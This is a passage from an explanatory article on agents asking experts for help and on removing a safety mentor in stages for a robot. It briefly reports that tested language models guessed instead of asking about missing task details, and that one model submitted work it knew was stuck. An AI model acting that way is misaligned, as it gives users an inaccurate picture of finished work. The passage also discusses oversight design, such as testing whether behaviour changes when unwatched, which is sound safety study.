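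Asking at random moments worked significantly better than all five measures, and about as well as software that looked for unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early, while the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much better a gate could do, the researchers trained two directly on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. The gate that received the game's images requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The gate that received only the agent's internal representation of the image requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent's network apparently had no useful information about the coin, probably because going right had always been enough to earn the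 reward. If so, no threshold on the agent's uncertainty could have detected a misplaced coin.

CoinRun is one game, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses across the 19 simulated environments of its YRC-Bench benchmark, which include mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agents trained without an expert, then faced changed conditions in which they could hand control to an expert and take it back. Their score was the task reward minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control.

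No method performed best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and in several, random requests for help again beat more sophisticated methods. In 10 environments, gates trained on the test conditions did substantially better than the best practical method. The benchmark scores methods on reward and a penalty for help, so it does not show how many requests came before a mistake.

Danesh and colleagues also propose tuning a gate on the training tasks, before the agent meets new conditions. A deliberately undertrained agent asks for help, and the fully trained agent acts as the expert. Methods tuned this way gave the best results in 14 of the 19 environments.

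*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) measured how soon a real robot arm requested help. The software uses the uncertainty in a vision-language-action model's output to predict whether the robot needs help. One version learned from people's labels for every step, and another only from whether each attempt succeeded.

| Measure | Labels for every step | Success or failure only |
|---|---|---|
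| Average time to first request in failed attempts | 5.6 steps | 7.9 steps |
| Share of steps with a request, failed attempts | 47% | 10.5% |
| Share of steps with a request, successful attempts | 4.7% | 0.8% |

Detailed labels led to earlier requests for help but also to more unnecessary ones. The attempts lasted about 15 steps, so the first request typically came a third to a half of the way through. Because this time is measured from the start of the attempt, it doesn't show whether the request came before or after the decisive error. A safety test should instead measure the time between the request and the last moment when help could have prevented the accident.

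Some systems ask for help late by design. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent asks a person only after more than three consecutive parts of its task have timed out. Jiang and colleagues train a robot to ask when help is likely to be useful, but they reward it based on how much new area it explores, with no separate term for accidents. Early warning is not always enough. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites one study in which alarms came too late or prompted needless interventions, and another that predicted failures early but found no intervention that reliably improved success.

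Language models often do not ask for help when they need it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave four models programming and database tasks with three to five essential details missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The models could ask about each detail, but got an answer only if their question was specific. When given all the details, they completed 86–91% of the database tasks. When they had to ask, they completed 5–39% of the database tasks and at most about a tenth of the programming tasks. They often guessed and carried on. In one category of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway 45% of the time.

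Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers also showed that training can improve this behaviour. When they rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

### Withdrawing the mentor in stages

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using a safety filter early in training and gradually removing it as the agent's own policy becomes safe. For the corridor robot, a designer could do this in four stages. The policy stays frozen throughout, and the designer returns to stage 1 after any retraining.

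| Stage | Protection | Move on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mentor watches every step, and a block ends the episode | 300 episodes pass with no blocks or falls | The mentor blocks a dangerous move, or the robot falls |
| 2 | Nobody intervenes, but a net covers the stairwell | 3,000 episodes pass with no falls into the net | The robot falls into the net |
| 3 | The robot does its normal work behind a barrier that records contact | 30,000 episodes pass with no contact | The robot touches the barrier, or a recording shows a new danger |
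| 4 | No barrier | The designer keeps counting indefinitely | An accident or near miss occurs, or the policy, building or work changes |

Stage 1 takes about five hours of watching at one minute per episode, which is enough to catch frequent mistakes. A policy that would fall once in 1,000 episodes has a 74% chance of passing stage 1 but only a 5% chance of passing stage 2. Stage 2 also shows whether the robot behaves differently when the mentor is absent. It should include unfamiliar layouts and difficult starting positions, along with enough ordinary episodes to support the 3/n bound on their own.

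In stage 3, the mentor reviews a random sample of recordings instead of watching live. The sample includes some recordings from places the robot rarely visits. Reviewing 1% of 500 hours takes five hours. If nobody will answer the robot's requests for help in stage 4, the designer has to switch off those requests in stages 2 and 3 too, so that the test covers the policy that will work alone.

When a stage stops, the designer investigates, retrains if necessary and starts again from stage 1, with a longer test to allow for the extra attempt. If stage 4 stops, the designer puts the barrier back up before doing any of this. Passing stage 3 shows only that the accident rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 under the tested conditions. If even one fall would be unacceptable, the designer should stop after stage 3 and leave the barrier in place.
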